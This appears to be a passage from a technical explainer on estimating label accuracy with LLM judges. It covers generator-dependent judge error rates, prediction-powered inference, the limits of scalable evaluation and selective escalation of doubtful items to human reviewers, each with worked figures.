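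The judge's error rates can also change with the model that wrote the labels. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 90% for both generators, but its specificity is 70% for generator A and only 50% for generator B, because it shares more of B's errors. If 65% of A's labels and 60% of B's are correct, the judge will pass 69% of A's labels and 74% of B's. A developer who measured the judge's error rates only on A's labels and used them to correct both pass rates would estimate that 65% of A's labels and 73% of B's are correct, and wrongly conclude that B is better.

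*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. With Mistral Large as the judge, the denominator was 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also did much worse on Gemma 3's answers. Mistral Large shows nearly the same gap, so it probably isn't caused by the two Gemma models sharing errors. Fiedler advises measuring the denominator separately for each model and reporting it along with the difference between models.

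### Prediction-powered inference

In prediction-powered inference, the judge checks every item and a person checks a random sample. To estimate the share of all labels that a person would accept, take the judge's pass rate on all items, add the person's pass rate on the sample, and subtract the judge's pass rate on the sample. If the judge accepts 82% of all labels, and on the sample it accepts 81% while the person accepts 75%, the estimate is 82 + (75 − 81) = 76%.

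A refined version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they don't match the person's well. With the best weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone. The table compares the methods for a dataset in which 60% of the labels are correct, with 200 human labels and a very large number of judged items.

| 95% margin of error | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 70% | Both 95% |
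|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Corrected pass rate | ±8.6 points | ±3.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±5.3 points | ±3.0 points |

With the weaker judge, the corrected pass rate is less precise than one estimated from the human labels alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both before the corrected rate can be more precise. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot replies, was good enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

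When the human labels come from an earlier batch, the corrected pass rate can be more accurate than subtracting the judge's earlier overestimate. Suppose people checked a batch with 60% correct labels, where the weaker judge's pass rate was 6 points too high. In a new batch with 90% correct labels, the same judge accepts 84%. Subtracting the old 6 points gives 78%, while the corrected pass rate gives 90%. This works only if the judge's error rates have stayed the same, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology example.

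Neither method can replace many human labels if the judge isn't good enough. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that for yes-or-no verdicts, no unbiased method that uses only the two sets of verdicts beats prediction-powered inference with the best weight. It multiplies the value of each human label by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They then prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it evaluates. The judge can then at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many items it checks.

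Many judges fall under this limit. If 90% of a generator's labels are correct, a judge with 90% accuracy is no more accurate than one that accepts everything. It can still be of some use. Suppose it rejects all 100 wrong labels in a set of 1,000, along with 100 correct ones. The multiplier is then 1.8, so 200 human labels are as useful as 360 would be without the judge.

In Dorner and colleagues' main experiments, on MMLU and MT-Bench, the multiplier stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. A judge can save more expert labels on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. The limit also applies to people who stand in for experts. If crowdworkers are no more accurate than the model, their verdicts can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

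### Sending only doubtful items to people

Some developers save human time by trusting a judge's confident verdicts and passing the rest on. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) adds a statistical guarantee to this approach. The developer picks a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and collects human verdicts on about 500 items. The method starts with a very strict confidence threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step, it calculates an upper limit on how often the judge's verdicts above the threshold disagree with people's, and it stops before that limit exceeds 10%. The accepted verdicts then meet the target with a probability of at least 90%.

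If a judge's confidence on an item is below a threshold, the item goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If the last judge's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict and the developer can ask a person.

The judges' stated confidence and the probabilities they gave their answers were both too high. Jung and colleagues instead estimated confidence by showing the judge examples from several human annotators, one annotator at a time, and averaging the resulting probabilities. On a collection of summaries, the full method accepted verdicts on 56% of the items and met the 90% target in 91% of 1,000 trials. Treating GPT-4's probabilities as accurate led to accepted verdicts on 90% of the items but met the target in only 42% of trials.

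The guarantee applies to the accepted verdicts as a whole, and it allows up to 10% of them to be wrong. In the worked example, if a developer treats unanimity as confidence, 93.5% of the accepted labels are correct. That meets the target, but no person sees the 392 wrong ones, which could all be in one subject. The rule is weakest where judges are confidently wrong together, as with Jev's most confident errors on the rubric tasks.

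Items that the judges decline to label are also harder for people. In Jung and colleagues' data, an average of 82% of annotators sided with the majority on these items, compared with 90% on the accepted ones. People checking these items would therefore spend their time on debatable labels, while an expert might immediately recognise an error that the judges confidently share. Dorner and colleagues add that withholding verdicts can distort comparisons between models if judges do it more often for good models than for bad ones, or the reverse.

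A developer who uses such a rule already has a small spot-check of the confident verdicts. If the method accepts 56% of items, about 280 of the 500 human verdicts are on accepted items, and perhaps 20 of those differ from the judge's. An expert can read all 20 in an afternoon and see whether the errors are scattered or come from one mistaken assumption.
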